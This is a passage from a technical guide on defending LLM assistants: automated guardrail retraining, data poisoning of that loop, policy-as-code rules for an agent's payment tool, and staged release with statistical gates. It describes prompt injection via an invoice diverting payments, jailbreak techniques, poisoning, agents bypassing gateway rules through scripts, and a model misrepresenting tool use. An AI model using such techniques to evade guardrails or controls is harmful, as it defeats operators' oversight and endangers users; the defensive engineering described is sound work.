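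SESG next runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each generated example. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 80% or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones. For the label that the guardrail handles worse, it keeps one easy example for every four hard ones, and for the other label, one for every two.

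For example, Sangfor's original guardrail wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless role-play prompts in the company's test set. The published totals imply that about 1,100 of the harmless training examples were hard, compared with about 570 of the harmful ones. SESG added easy examples of both kinds, for a total of roughly 1,380 harmless and 860 harmful examples. The easy examples kept the set from being even more skewed towards harmless prompts and helped the guardrail retain what it already did well.

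When Ming and colleagues left out the easy examples, F1 fell by 8 to 9 points on both threats they tested. Swapping the two rates raised the false-positive rate on gambling from 1.5% to 8.0% but lowered F1 on role-play by only about one point. Training on all 4,000 examples gave nearly the same results as training on the selected ones. The clearest benefit of selection is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

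**Retraining and release.** SESG does not continue training the deployed guardrail. In each round it starts again from the same base model and trains on the selected examples from every round so far, so old threats stay in the data. It then applies a fixed rule to the F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| At least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release the new version |
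| Below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| Anything else | Train further, with heavier penalties for missed attacks than for false alarms, and test again |

If a threat fails a second time, a person takes over. The rule has no separate limit on false positives. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, a guardrail that caught every attack but flagged 10% of the harmless requests would score 95.2 and pass. The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so the score on an old threat could fall 4 points every round without stopping a release. That did not happen in the six rounds Ming and colleagues describe. The score on the first threat they added, jailbreaks in classical Chinese, was 96.65 after its own round and 96.24 after the last.

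### How well the pipeline worked

From April to June 2026, Sangfor found 15 new threats that its guardrail had to cover, and SESG handled 14 of them without staff taking over. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the security team after two failed rounds. The models that generate SESG's examples are weak in such languages.

Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats in a table of F1 scores for the original guardrail, the version trained on each threat, and AdaptiveGuard, which they ran on the same tests.

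| New threat | Original guardrail | After its own round | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 93.59 |
| False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 21.56 | 98.98 | 18.80 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 70.05 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 86.35 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.13 | 98.44 | 94.49 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 57.95 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

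AdaptiveGuard came close to SESG on the three jailbreak techniques but failed on the territorial claims. A false statement about a city reads like any other sentence, so the detector for unusual prompts never fired and AdaptiveGuard never trained on the new category. The same happened with dangerous safety advice. Such a detector is therefore a poor trigger for threats that look like ordinary text, which are also the cases where Sangfor depends most on its customers.

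Learning the new threats did not noticeably reduce the guardrail's general performance. Scores on six public safety benchmarks stayed roughly level over the six rounds. For example, one rose from 86.29 to 88.46 and another fell from 77.00 to 76.76.

The developers measured their own product, however, on test sets drawn mostly from their own traffic. They say the sets consist of harmful requests that the guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, plus some harmless examples written by staff. This selection makes the original guardrail look worse than it would on a random sample. Some sets are also small. The one for dangerous safety advice has 184 requests, and a score of 99.21 on it amounts to two mistakes. The harm categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where Sangfor sells the product, so other operators would not want to block everything on the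 list.

As a check, Ming and colleagues built three more sets from published jailbreak methods. The final guardrail scored 94.03, 97.08 and 92.36 on them. Because these sets contain no harmless requests, the scores convert directly into detection rates of about 89%, 94% and 86%, up from 60%, 70% and 56% for the original guardrail. The guardrail improved less on these outside attacks than on Sangfor's own traffic. Sangfor has published all nine test sets, so others can repeat the measurements.

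A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of staff time to confirm the threat and prepare the examples. Generating the data took about 5 hours, checking and selecting it took 3, and training took 6. The longer rounds needed the extra training stage, which added about 8 hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat to label examples, train the guardrail, study its mistakes and repeat the process, and they handled at most three or four threats a month. These hours don't include the time before anyone notices a threat, so the exposure window is longer.

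SESG has so far handled only single requests and single exchanges, which make up most of Sangfor's traffic. Handling an attack that builds up over a long conversation would need a different pipeline.

### When attackers supply the training data

Every loop of this kind learns from text that attackers wrote, so attackers can influence the next version of the guardrail. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found that bad samples making up only about 1% of the training data caused very high error rates in a classifier updated by rapid response. Researchers call this *poisoning*, and it is a serious objection to automatic updates because a poisoned guardrail could be worse than the outdated one it replaced.

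**Human confirmation.** Sangfor could start rounds automatically, but Ming and colleagues deliberately leave the decision to a person because this makes the loop harder to poison. A reviewer can read 30 examples carefully, whereas few operators could have someone read the 4,000 that SESG generates from them. Reviewers still make mistakes, and SESG's later label check relies on the reviewer's description, so if the description is wrong, wrong labels will pass the check. The self-labelling detector and GuardrailAgent have no such reviewer, so operators who use them depend entirely on the tests that come after training.

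An operator can keep a provenance record for each training example, listing the original request, the account that sent it, the model that generated the variant, the person who approved it and the round that added it. If an approved request later turns out to be bad, the operator can find and delete every example derived from it. Without the records, the operator might have to discard the whole round. The operator can also use the records to limit how much of the training set comes from any one account or source, though this works only if attackers cannot easily open many accounts.

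**Independent test sets.** A test set produced by the same loop as the training data can contain the same faults, like the tampered prompts in Shire and Kim's experiment. Sangfor excludes the examples that start a round from its test sets, and it added the three sets based on published attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, so they also recommend regular red teaming by people. They found that bugs in the surrounding software could let jailbreaks through even when the classifier worked, which is a reason to test the whole system.

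The operator should check the results for each group of messages separately, as after a model change. Suppose a faulty update makes the bank's guardrail block every question about foreign transfers, and these questions make up 0.2% of harmless messages. The overall false-positive rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%, which could pass as ordinary variation. The rate for foreign transfer questions alone would be 100%.

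SESG trains every version from the same base model, so its operator can remove a bad round later. If Sangfor found a fault in the fourth round after releasing the sixth, it could delete the fourth round's examples and train a new version in about six hours. If a guardrail is instead trained from its own previous version, the fault carries forward, and the operator would have to go back to a copy from before the fault and repeat every later update.

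Restoring an older model is not enough if the bad examples stay in the stored training data, because the next training round would use them again. Deleting a round, like any rollback, brings back the threat it stopped, so the operator needs a stopgap, perhaps a narrow rule, until it has clean examples for a new round.

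## Writing policies as versioned, tested code

A narrow rule is quick to write, but rules are easy to change carelessly, and one wrong line can create a new vulnerability or stop every customer's payments. Policy-as-code reduces that risk because people review and test each edit before releasing it.

### Where the rules take effect

Suppose the bank now lets its assistant pay bills. The model cannot move money by itself. It writes a request to use a *tool*, a function such as `send_payment`, and ordinary software carries out the request. Each request goes through four steps:

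1. An *enforcement point*, such as a gateway between the assistant and its tools, intercepts the call.
2. It tells a *decision engine* who is acting, which tool the assistant wants, with what arguments, and any relevant context, such as the time.
3. The engine evaluates the rules and returns "allow" or "deny".
4. The enforcement point runs the tool or returns an error, and the system logs the decision.

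AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the rules belong outside the model because a model that an attacker's text can influence cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits. The customer's identity comes from the login, which the model cannot alter. The model does supply the amount and payee, so the rules have to limit them. AWS's gateway denies everything that no rule permits. It also hides tools that the rules would always deny, so the model never calls them.

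The bank could instead write "never pay an account the customer has not approved" in the assistant's safety instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests, because they guide a model without guaranteeing its behavior. It recommends strict enforcement wherever people can define a policy exactly.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are open-source tools for writing policies as code. OPA is a decision engine that evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Cedar is a permissions language that AWS developed and uses in its own gateway.

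### Changing a payment rule

The bank starts with a limit of €1,000 per payment, written in Rego:

```rego
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_payment"
    input.args.amount <= 1000
}
```

`input` is the call that the gateway sends to OPA. OPA allows the payment only if every line in the `allow` block is true.

An attacker then hides instructions in an invoice, and the assistant pays €900 to the attacker's account. A lower limit would shrink each loss but also stop legitimate bills. The bank instead adds one line, so the assistant can pay only people the customer has already saved:

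```rego
allow if {
    input.tool == "send_payment"
    input.args.amount <= 1000
    input.args.payee in data.saved_payees[input.customer]
}
```

The bank supplies the list of saved payees. The model still fills in the payee, but a false entry doesn't help the attacker, because the tool sends the money to the payee the rule checked. A field such as "the customer approved this" would offer no protection, since the model could fill it in after reading the attacker's text. The assistant must also have no tool for saving payees, or the attacker could get it to save the new account first.

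A second employee then reviews the edit together with the incident that prompted it. The reviewer might point out that the edit would stop customers from paying a new plumber through the assistant, and ask the bank to direct those customers to its app.

The author also submits tests:

```rego
package payments_test

import data.payments

saved := {"ana": ["power-company"]}

test_saved_payee_allowed if {
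    payments.allow with input as {"tool": "send_payment",
        "customer": "ana",
        "args": {"payee": "power-company", "amount": 80}}
        with data.saved_payees as saved
}

test_new_payee_denied if {
    not payments.allow with input as {"tool": "send_payment",
        "customer": "ana",
        "args": {"payee": "new-account", "amount": 80}}
        with data.saved_payees as saved
}
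```

The `with` keyword replaces the real call and list with invented ones. `test_new_payee_denied` fails against the old rule and passes against the new one. If someone later deletes the added line, the test will fail again.

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes a coverage report that lists the lines no test has evaluated. Tests with full coverage can still miss mistakes. Both of the bank's tests use a payment of €80, so they would pass even if someone mistyped the limit as 10,000. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends *mutation tests*, which change a rule on purpose and check that some test fails. A mutation test would show that the bank also needs a test with a payment of €1,001. OPA's test command also reports success when it finds no tests to run, unless the operator sets an option to make it fail.

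### Finding what a change newly permits

Tests cover only the requests someone thought of. Cedar Analysis, an open-source tool from AWS, covers all possible requests. It translates the old and new rules into formulas and searches for a request r for which

old(r) = deny and new(r) = allow

A policy change grants nothing new if the old version already allowed every request that the new version allows. *SymCert* describes software for this kind of analysis that turns each problem it finds into a concrete request a reviewer can read.

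In an AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, but people could easily misread the extra condition as a restriction. Cedar Analysis marks the discount rule as "More permissive" and the unchanged refund rule as "Equivalent".

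The bank's added line should only remove permissions, so if the bank had written its rule in Cedar, any newly permitted payment in the report would mean the author had made a mistake. However, the analysis cannot determine whether a permission is wise, so it would not flag the original rule, which let the attacker take €900.

### Signing and releasing the rule

OPA packs rules and data into a file called a *bundle*. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains that each bundle can carry a revision, such as the identifier of the exact edit in the version-control system Git. The bank's release system then signs the bundle. The signature covers a list of the files and a *hash* of each one, a short code that changes if the file's content changes.

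OPA servers fetch new bundles and load them without restarting. In the documentation's example configuration, a server checks for updates every 10 to 20 seconds. Delivery therefore adds very little to the exposure window, and most further delay comes from the bank's decision to release the rule in stages.

If the signature or a hash does not match, the server keeps its old bundle and reports an error. This stops anyone from loading an altered rule. But if the server keeps rejecting a genuine update, the problem that update was meant to fix remains, so someone has to monitor these errors.

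Because servers may briefly run different versions, each entry in OPA's decision log records the revision as well as the call, the result and the time, according to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*. If a customer complains about a refused payment, the bank can look up the exact rule that blocked it. The bank can also remove sensitive fields, such as account numbers, before OPA sends the log elsewhere. If the bank limits the number of entries logged per second, OPA discards the excess, which would leave gaps in an audit.

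### Turning written policies into rules

Banks already have policies in ordinary prose, and a language model can translate them into code. AWS offers this for Cedar, with a model drafting the rules and software checking that they refer to real tools and arguments. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain conditions that can never be met.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often such drafts are defective. A model translated the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, both from a benchmark for customer-service agents. The model could combine only conditions from a fixed list, and it translated each policy five times so that the researchers could keep the rules most drafts agreed on. Even so, 37% of the 79 draft airline rules and 13% of the 53 draft shop rules were defective. For example, "authenticate the customer first"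 became a rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in.

Simple checks on tool names and arguments caught these defects without a language model. Removing defects and duplicates left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. The rules greatly reduced violations by an agent running on Gemma 4:

| Simulated company | Changes that broke policy, without rules | With rules |
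|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Shop | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the rules in place, but it completed at least as many tasks. The 66.3% figure comes from a strict reading of when the customer must confirm a change. Under a looser reading, the figure is 36.8% and the rules cut violations about 14-fold instead of 26-fold.

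A rule can look sound and still be wrong. The model turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by running the rule on recorded calls from an agent that had no rules. The rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task.

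They also tested payment rules much like the bank's on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The rules let the agent pay only accounts the user had named or paid before. They compared these rules with Progent, which has a language model write new rules for each user request.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
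| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| Rules from the written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Progent failed mainly on requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", where the user had not named an account, so the rule written for that request could not restrict the payee. The fixed rule also refused legitimate payments when the account number appeared only in the bill. With 16 ordinary tasks, the drop from 79.2% to 70.8% could be chance.

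Ordinary task completion fell much more in the benchmark's workplace-chat tests, where agents often have to act on names they find in messages. Correcting a defective rule there stopped the 15 attacks (out of 105) that had got through, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, a rate few companies would accept.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar. Other researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand and reported no violations of those 23. Mondl and colleagues checked recordings of the same agent against their longer list of Cedar rules and found that it would have blocked 55.7% of the runs.

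They present this as evidence of better coverage, but it may also be a sign of over-blocking. In the same recordings, 86 runs of ordinary tasks tried to write to a record, and the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of them. Two of the rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have done so after a refusal and then finished the task, which a recording cannot show. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the agent would complete under their rules, and they warn that developers turn off protections that get in the way too often.

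Translations may also depend on the original policy's wording. *Text2NGAC* (2026) found that paraphrasing policy sentences lowered translation accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. The test used only 38 sentences, so the true drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points.

### Policies that a model reads at run time

Some policies can't be written as rules about amounts and payees. Whether a reply counts as personal investment advice depends on its meaning, so the bank needs a classifier. A traditional guardrail learns its categories during training and may not follow a different policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested image guardrails under five policies and found that Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy and 0 under three others.

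A *policy-reading guardrail* is a language model that receives the policy as text with every message. Operators can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model applied several policies at once and had to label each message correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of messages, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for a model OpenAI uses internally.

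This test is hard because a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better on complex risks. OpenAI's internal model is too slow and costly to run on everything, so smaller classifiers select the content it checks.

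*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares guardrails on policies from 20 categories kept out of its own model's training. The table gives F1 scores and average time per message.

| Guardrail | F1 on unseen policies | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| DynaGuard, without written reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard, with written reasoning | 79.4 | 6.7 |
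| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, without reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only on hard policies | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 88.8 | 3.9 |

Gemma 4, a general-purpose model not trained as a guardrail, scored highest. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made gpt-oss-safeguard slower and less accurate. Kazemi Rad and colleagues made the test set with the same process as the training data for their model, AdaGuard, which may favour it. By comparison, Yu and colleagues' rules take microseconds per call.

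Models that read a policy also have to ignore risks that the current policy does not cover. *SingGuard* (2026) trained a guardrail to do this and raised its accuracy when policies change from 65% to 74%.

The bank gives up predictability to gain flexibility. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to collect a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms of service. A Claude Haiku model judged this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from", though the phrases mean the same thing. *LPG* (2026) reports that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on what they learned in training.

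No tool can list every verdict that an edit to such a policy will change, whereas Cedar Analysis can do this for rules. The bank therefore has to rerun its labelled test messages after every edit, even one that only tidies the wording. It also makes sense to keep payment limits in exact rules and leave only questions of meaning to the model.

Policy rules and model-based guardrails can work together. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a Cedar rule that compares a guardrail's score, from 0 to 1, with a threshold. The threshold is exact and anyone can review it, but the score still comes from a model.

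### What belongs in one version

The revision number of the rules is not enough to identify how a customer's request was handled, because several other parts of the system can also change the outcome. Changing any one of those parts without the others can cause problems.

| Part | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Rules and their data | The list of saved payees is out of date, so the assistant cannot pay someone the customer saved yesterday |
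| Tool definitions | A developer renames `amount` to `value`, and the bank's rule denies every payment |
| Decision engine | A rule passes its tests on one engine and behaves differently on another |
| Guardrail weights and thresholds | A retrained guardrail scores messages differently, and the old threshold blocks too many |
| Prose policies and the model that reads them | A new version of the reading model gives different verdicts on the same text |
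| Safety instructions | The assistant keeps offering payments that the rules now refuse |
| The protected model | A probe receives different internal numbers and its false-positive rate jumps |

The renamed argument could have done more damage if the bank's rule had been written to forbid payments above €1,000. With no amount to compare, that rule would have allowed every payment. The actual rule allows a payment only if the amount is within the limit, so a missing amount blocks the payment. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer rules that require a condition to be met.

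Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, explains that the toolkit switches to a simpler built-in evaluator if OPA is not installed. That evaluator handles common patterns but not the whole Rego language, so a developer's laptop and the live system could evaluate the same file differently if only one of them has OPA installed.

The bank can record all these versions in one release file. OPA's bundle format has a free-form field that can hold them, and rules can read it. So the bank could write a rule that denies payments when the model making the call is not the version the bank tested.

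A joint version does not have to delay an urgent rule change. If only the payment rule changes, the bank reruns the rule tests and a few end-to-end cases. A new model requires the full regression suite and a new threshold check.

### An unreviewed change to Grok's instructions

Safety instructions need the same review as rules, as an incident at Elon Musk's xAI showed. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that the change told Grok to give a set answer on a sensitive political topic. For several hours, Grok spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed the problem, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

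xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. Its statement, which IT-Online quotes, says that someone had bypassed the process. The company had blamed an earlier episode, in February 2025, on an unauthorised change too, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls.

Afterwards, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited comments on every change. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team and additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. Publication helps outsiders spot a bad change if the live system uses the published text, and monitoring shortens the time to notice one. Only the additional checks could prevent a repeat, but xAI did not describe them in its statement or explain how the original change had at first gone unnoticed.

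A signed release would have made the bypass harder. If servers load only instructions that the release system has signed, and the release system signs only text that a second person has approved, an employee cannot put a new prompt into service alone. Someone with access to the signing key or the servers' settings still could, so the bank should restrict and log that access. OPA loads unsigned bundles unless someone configures it to require a signature.

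### What rules miss

A rule checks an action, not the reason for it. If an attacker diverts a payment to a payee the customer has already saved, the bank's new rule allows it. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, this happened in 8 of 288 attacks.

Rules can also miss a change in circumstances. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) collected 24 cases in which a normally sensible action becomes harmful. For example, logging a problem and waiting for a colleague is usually cautious, but not when someone has to stop a process immediately. Neither a text-matching rule nor a model judging each action against a fixed policy caught any of the 24. The model also blocked 6 of the 24 correct responses.

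Cedar stores no state between requests, and neither version of the bank's Rego rule checks earlier payments. Ten payments of €1,000 to a saved payee would therefore all pass. To cap the daily total, the bank has to keep a running sum elsewhere and supply it with each request.

Some actions never reach the gateway. For example, an agent that can run programs might start a script that does what the rules forbid the agent to do directly. *ActPlane* (2026) instead enforces rules in the operating system, where they can also cover programs started by the agent's scripts. One of its example rules stops an agent from saving code changes until the tests have passed.

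A mathematical proof about a policy rule doesn't cover the rule's inputs. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies policy code before use, but a language model fills in the code's inputs while the agent runs. If that model supplies the wrong payee, the verified code evaluates the wrong payment.

As rules accumulate, they can also combine in unintended ways. Microsoft's tutorial includes a Rego file with three `allow` rules. The first permits web searches, the second lets administrators do anything, and the third, which a comment describes as blocking file deletion, permits every other tool. Rego allows a request if any one of the rules does, so every user can run any tool except file deletion, including one that executes code, and administrators can still delete files. A test that an ordinary user cannot run code would have exposed the mistake.

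Combining rule systems can also cause errors. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Microsoft's toolkit can combine Cedar with its own rules, but it checks its own rules first and stops at the first match. If one of those rules permits an action, the toolkit never checks whether Cedar forbids it.

Yu and colleagues' automatic checks examine rules one at a time, so they can miss two rules that block each other. The bank can limit the build-up of emergency rules by giving each one an owner and an expiry date, and by checking at expiry whether the retrained guardrail now stops the attack. OPA's log can record which rules applied to each request, but a rule that has not applied for months may still be the only defence against a rare attack. Before deleting a rule, the bank should replay the original attack without it.

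## Releasing a mitigation in stages

A mitigation that has passed its tests can still fail on live traffic, because no test set contains everything people type. Operators therefore release it in stages. Each stage has a *gate*, a condition the mitigation must meet before it reaches more users.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant with 10 million requests a day has a retrained guardrail that should block the new attack. Its operator might plan the release like this:

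| Stage | What the operator measures | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on a million logged requests | Requests on which the old and new guardrails disagree, known attacks caught | Too many harmless requests newly flagged, or a known attack gets through |
| Shadow mode on all live traffic | Flag rate overall and by segment, delay, errors, computing load | A flag rate above the limit in any large segment, or missing scores |
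| Canary, 1% of users | Flag rate against a comparison group, complaints, repeated and abandoned requests | A significant rise or fall in flags, or more abandoned requests |
| Wider cohorts, 10% and then 50% | The same measures for smaller segments | Harm to any one language, region or customer |
| Full release | The same measures against a saved reference | A fault that justifies a rollback |

### Replay on logged traffic

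In the replay, the old guardrail flags 10,000 of the million requests and the new one flags 12,000. The operator also counts changed verdicts, as in a regression suite. The new guardrail flags 3,000 requests that the old one passed and passes 1,000 that the old one flagged. If staff read 200 of the newly flagged requests and find 190 harmless, the new guardrail would wrongly stop about 28,500 requests a day that used to pass.

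A guardrail is easy to replay because it only scores text. To test a new model or safety instruction, the operator has to generate new answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write one. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of undesired behavior, such as lying about using a tool. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic to see whether its forecasts were right.

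OpenAI tested the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a behavior forecast to appear in 10 of every 100,000 answers might actually appear in 15, or in 7. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least that factor. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7.

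*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the announcement, gives less favorable results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay did better on only 11 of 20 behaviors, and its average score was no better. Its worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and engineers may be able to remove those differences.

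Sessions are harder to replay when the assistant takes actions, because a replayed payment must not move money. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and a database of earlier tool responses, a classifier could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

Replayed logs may also contain few or no examples of an attack. OpenAI says its method cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical attack makes up 1 in 100,000 requests, so a million logged requests would contain about ten attempts. A log recorded before the attack was discovered would contain none.

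### Shadow mode

Shadow mode replaces the old log with today's traffic, while the old guardrail still decides what to block.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final guardrail this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, from December 1, 2025. Testing on live traffic matters because public data can give a misleading flag rate. They had set two earlier guardrails to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but those guardrails flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. An operator who relied on WildChat would have expected up to 2.6 times as many blocks as users got. On another service, the operator might expect too few blocks.

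Cunningham and colleagues also measured the system's compute use during the month in shadow. A probe that needs little compute reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 requests a day for the hypothetical assistant.

*Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots* describes a similar practice at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites and uses classifiers to detect automated visitors. A new model becomes a candidate for release when it beats the old one on most of Cloudflare's test datasets, so it could still be worse on a few. Cloudflare then runs every new model in shadow mode and breaks its scores down by device, browser, operating system and customer.

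Because both guardrails score the same requests, shadow mode can detect small differences quickly. In the replay example, the verdicts differ on 0.4% of requests and the flag rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. About 7,800 requests are enough to detect that rise reliably, and the assistant receives that many in just over a minute. The operator should still run shadow mode for at least a week, since weekend traffic may differ from weekday traffic.

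Rules can also run in shadow mode. Before the bank starts refusing payments to unsaved payees, it can log every payment the rule would have stopped and count how many were ordinary bills.

Shadow mode cannot show how people react to being blocked. Some customers will reword the request, some will call the bank and others will give up. The operator can learn this only by letting the new guardrail block real requests.

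### The canary share

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three things a canary rollout needs: a way to apply the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that acts on that judgement.

The operator of the hypothetical assistant gives the new guardrail to a random 1% of users, who send about 100,000 requests a day. Another random 1% stay on the old guardrail as a comparison group. The number of requests needed in each group depends on the flag rates p₁ and p₂ that the operator wants to tell apart:

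n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a doubling of the flag rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 requests per group, or half an hour of traffic. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 per group, or ten hours. After full release, that smaller rise would still stop 20,000 more requests a day.

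The formula treats requests as independent, but requests from the same person tend to be similar. If each user sends ten requests and the correlation between them is 0.1, the operator needs about 1.9 times as many requests as the formula gives.

A gate that requires only "no significant difference" is too easy to pass, because a short canary rarely finds one. Suppose the operator stops after 2,300 requests per group, with 23 flags in the comparison group and 28 in the canary. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in flag rate runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.8. A rise of 0.8 points would mean about 80,000 more stopped requests a day. A better gate requires the whole interval to lie below the largest rise the operator would accept.

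Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first Constitutional Classifiers did not raise refusals on its production traffic by a statistically significant amount. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless write that the system's 0.38% refusal rate, together with a 23% increase in computing, limited its use in production. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.38% refusal rate would be 38,000 refusals.

### Checking the results early

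Checking a canary rollout every hour can catch a guardrail that is blocking half the customers well before a ten-hour rollout ends. But as with the daily drift test, repeating an ordinary 5% test makes false alarms more likely. Ten hourly checks would give a harmless update about a 19% chance of failing, so canary rollouts need sequential tests too.

Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, designed one for canary rollouts, among other uses. Lindon worked at Netflix and Malek at DeepMind. Their test counts events, such as errors or completed sign-ins, and needs only the number in each group. If two equally large groups have the same flag rate, the next flagged request is equally likely to come from either. With a flagged requests from the canary and n from both groups together, the simplest version of the test computes

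odds = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, a))

C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items out of n. The odds compare two explanations of the counts, one in which the canary's share of flags could be anything and one in which it is exactly half. The operator stops the rollout when the odds reach 20. As with the betting test for drift, if the update is harmless, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

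If the comparison group has 30 flags and the canary has 60, the odds are 20.2 and the rollout stops. At flag rates of 1% and 2%, this takes about 3,000 requests per group, or about 43 minutes. A badly broken guardrail that flags 10% of requests would reach 11 flags against 1 in under two minutes, giving odds of 26.

A sequential test takes longer to detect small changes than a single planned test. If the counts follow the true rates, the odds reach 20 for a rise from 1% to 1.2% after about 71,000 requests per group, compared with 43,000 for the planned test. An operator can use the sequential test to stop a bad update early and require the full planned sample before a good one moves on.

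Flag rates rise and fall during the day, which would distort a comparison between this afternoon and last night. Lindon and Malek avoid this by running the two groups at the same time. If a news story doubles the flag rate in both groups, the next flag is still equally likely to come from either.

The same test can check whether the random assignment works. If a million people use the assistant each day, a 1% canary should have 10,000 users, give or take about 100. If only 9,500 appear in the logs, something is removing users, perhaps because the new guardrail crashes on certain requests before it logs them. The missing users may be the ones the guardrail harmed, so the operator should stop and find the cause before trusting any other result from the canary.

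### Too few attacks to measure

A canary measures a mitigation's harm to ordinary users well because there are many of them, but it measures protection poorly because few attacks reach it. The hypothetical assistant receives 100 attempts at the new attack a day, so a 1% canary gets about one a day on average, and none on more than a third of days.

Suppose the old guardrail catches 50% of attempts and the new one 95%. Showing that difference takes about 12 attempts per group, or 12 days at one attempt per group per day. Distinguishing a 95% catch rate from a 90% one takes about 430 attempts per group, or more than a year, and by then the attackers would have changed their methods. Someone would also have to recognise the attempts that neither guardrail flagged.

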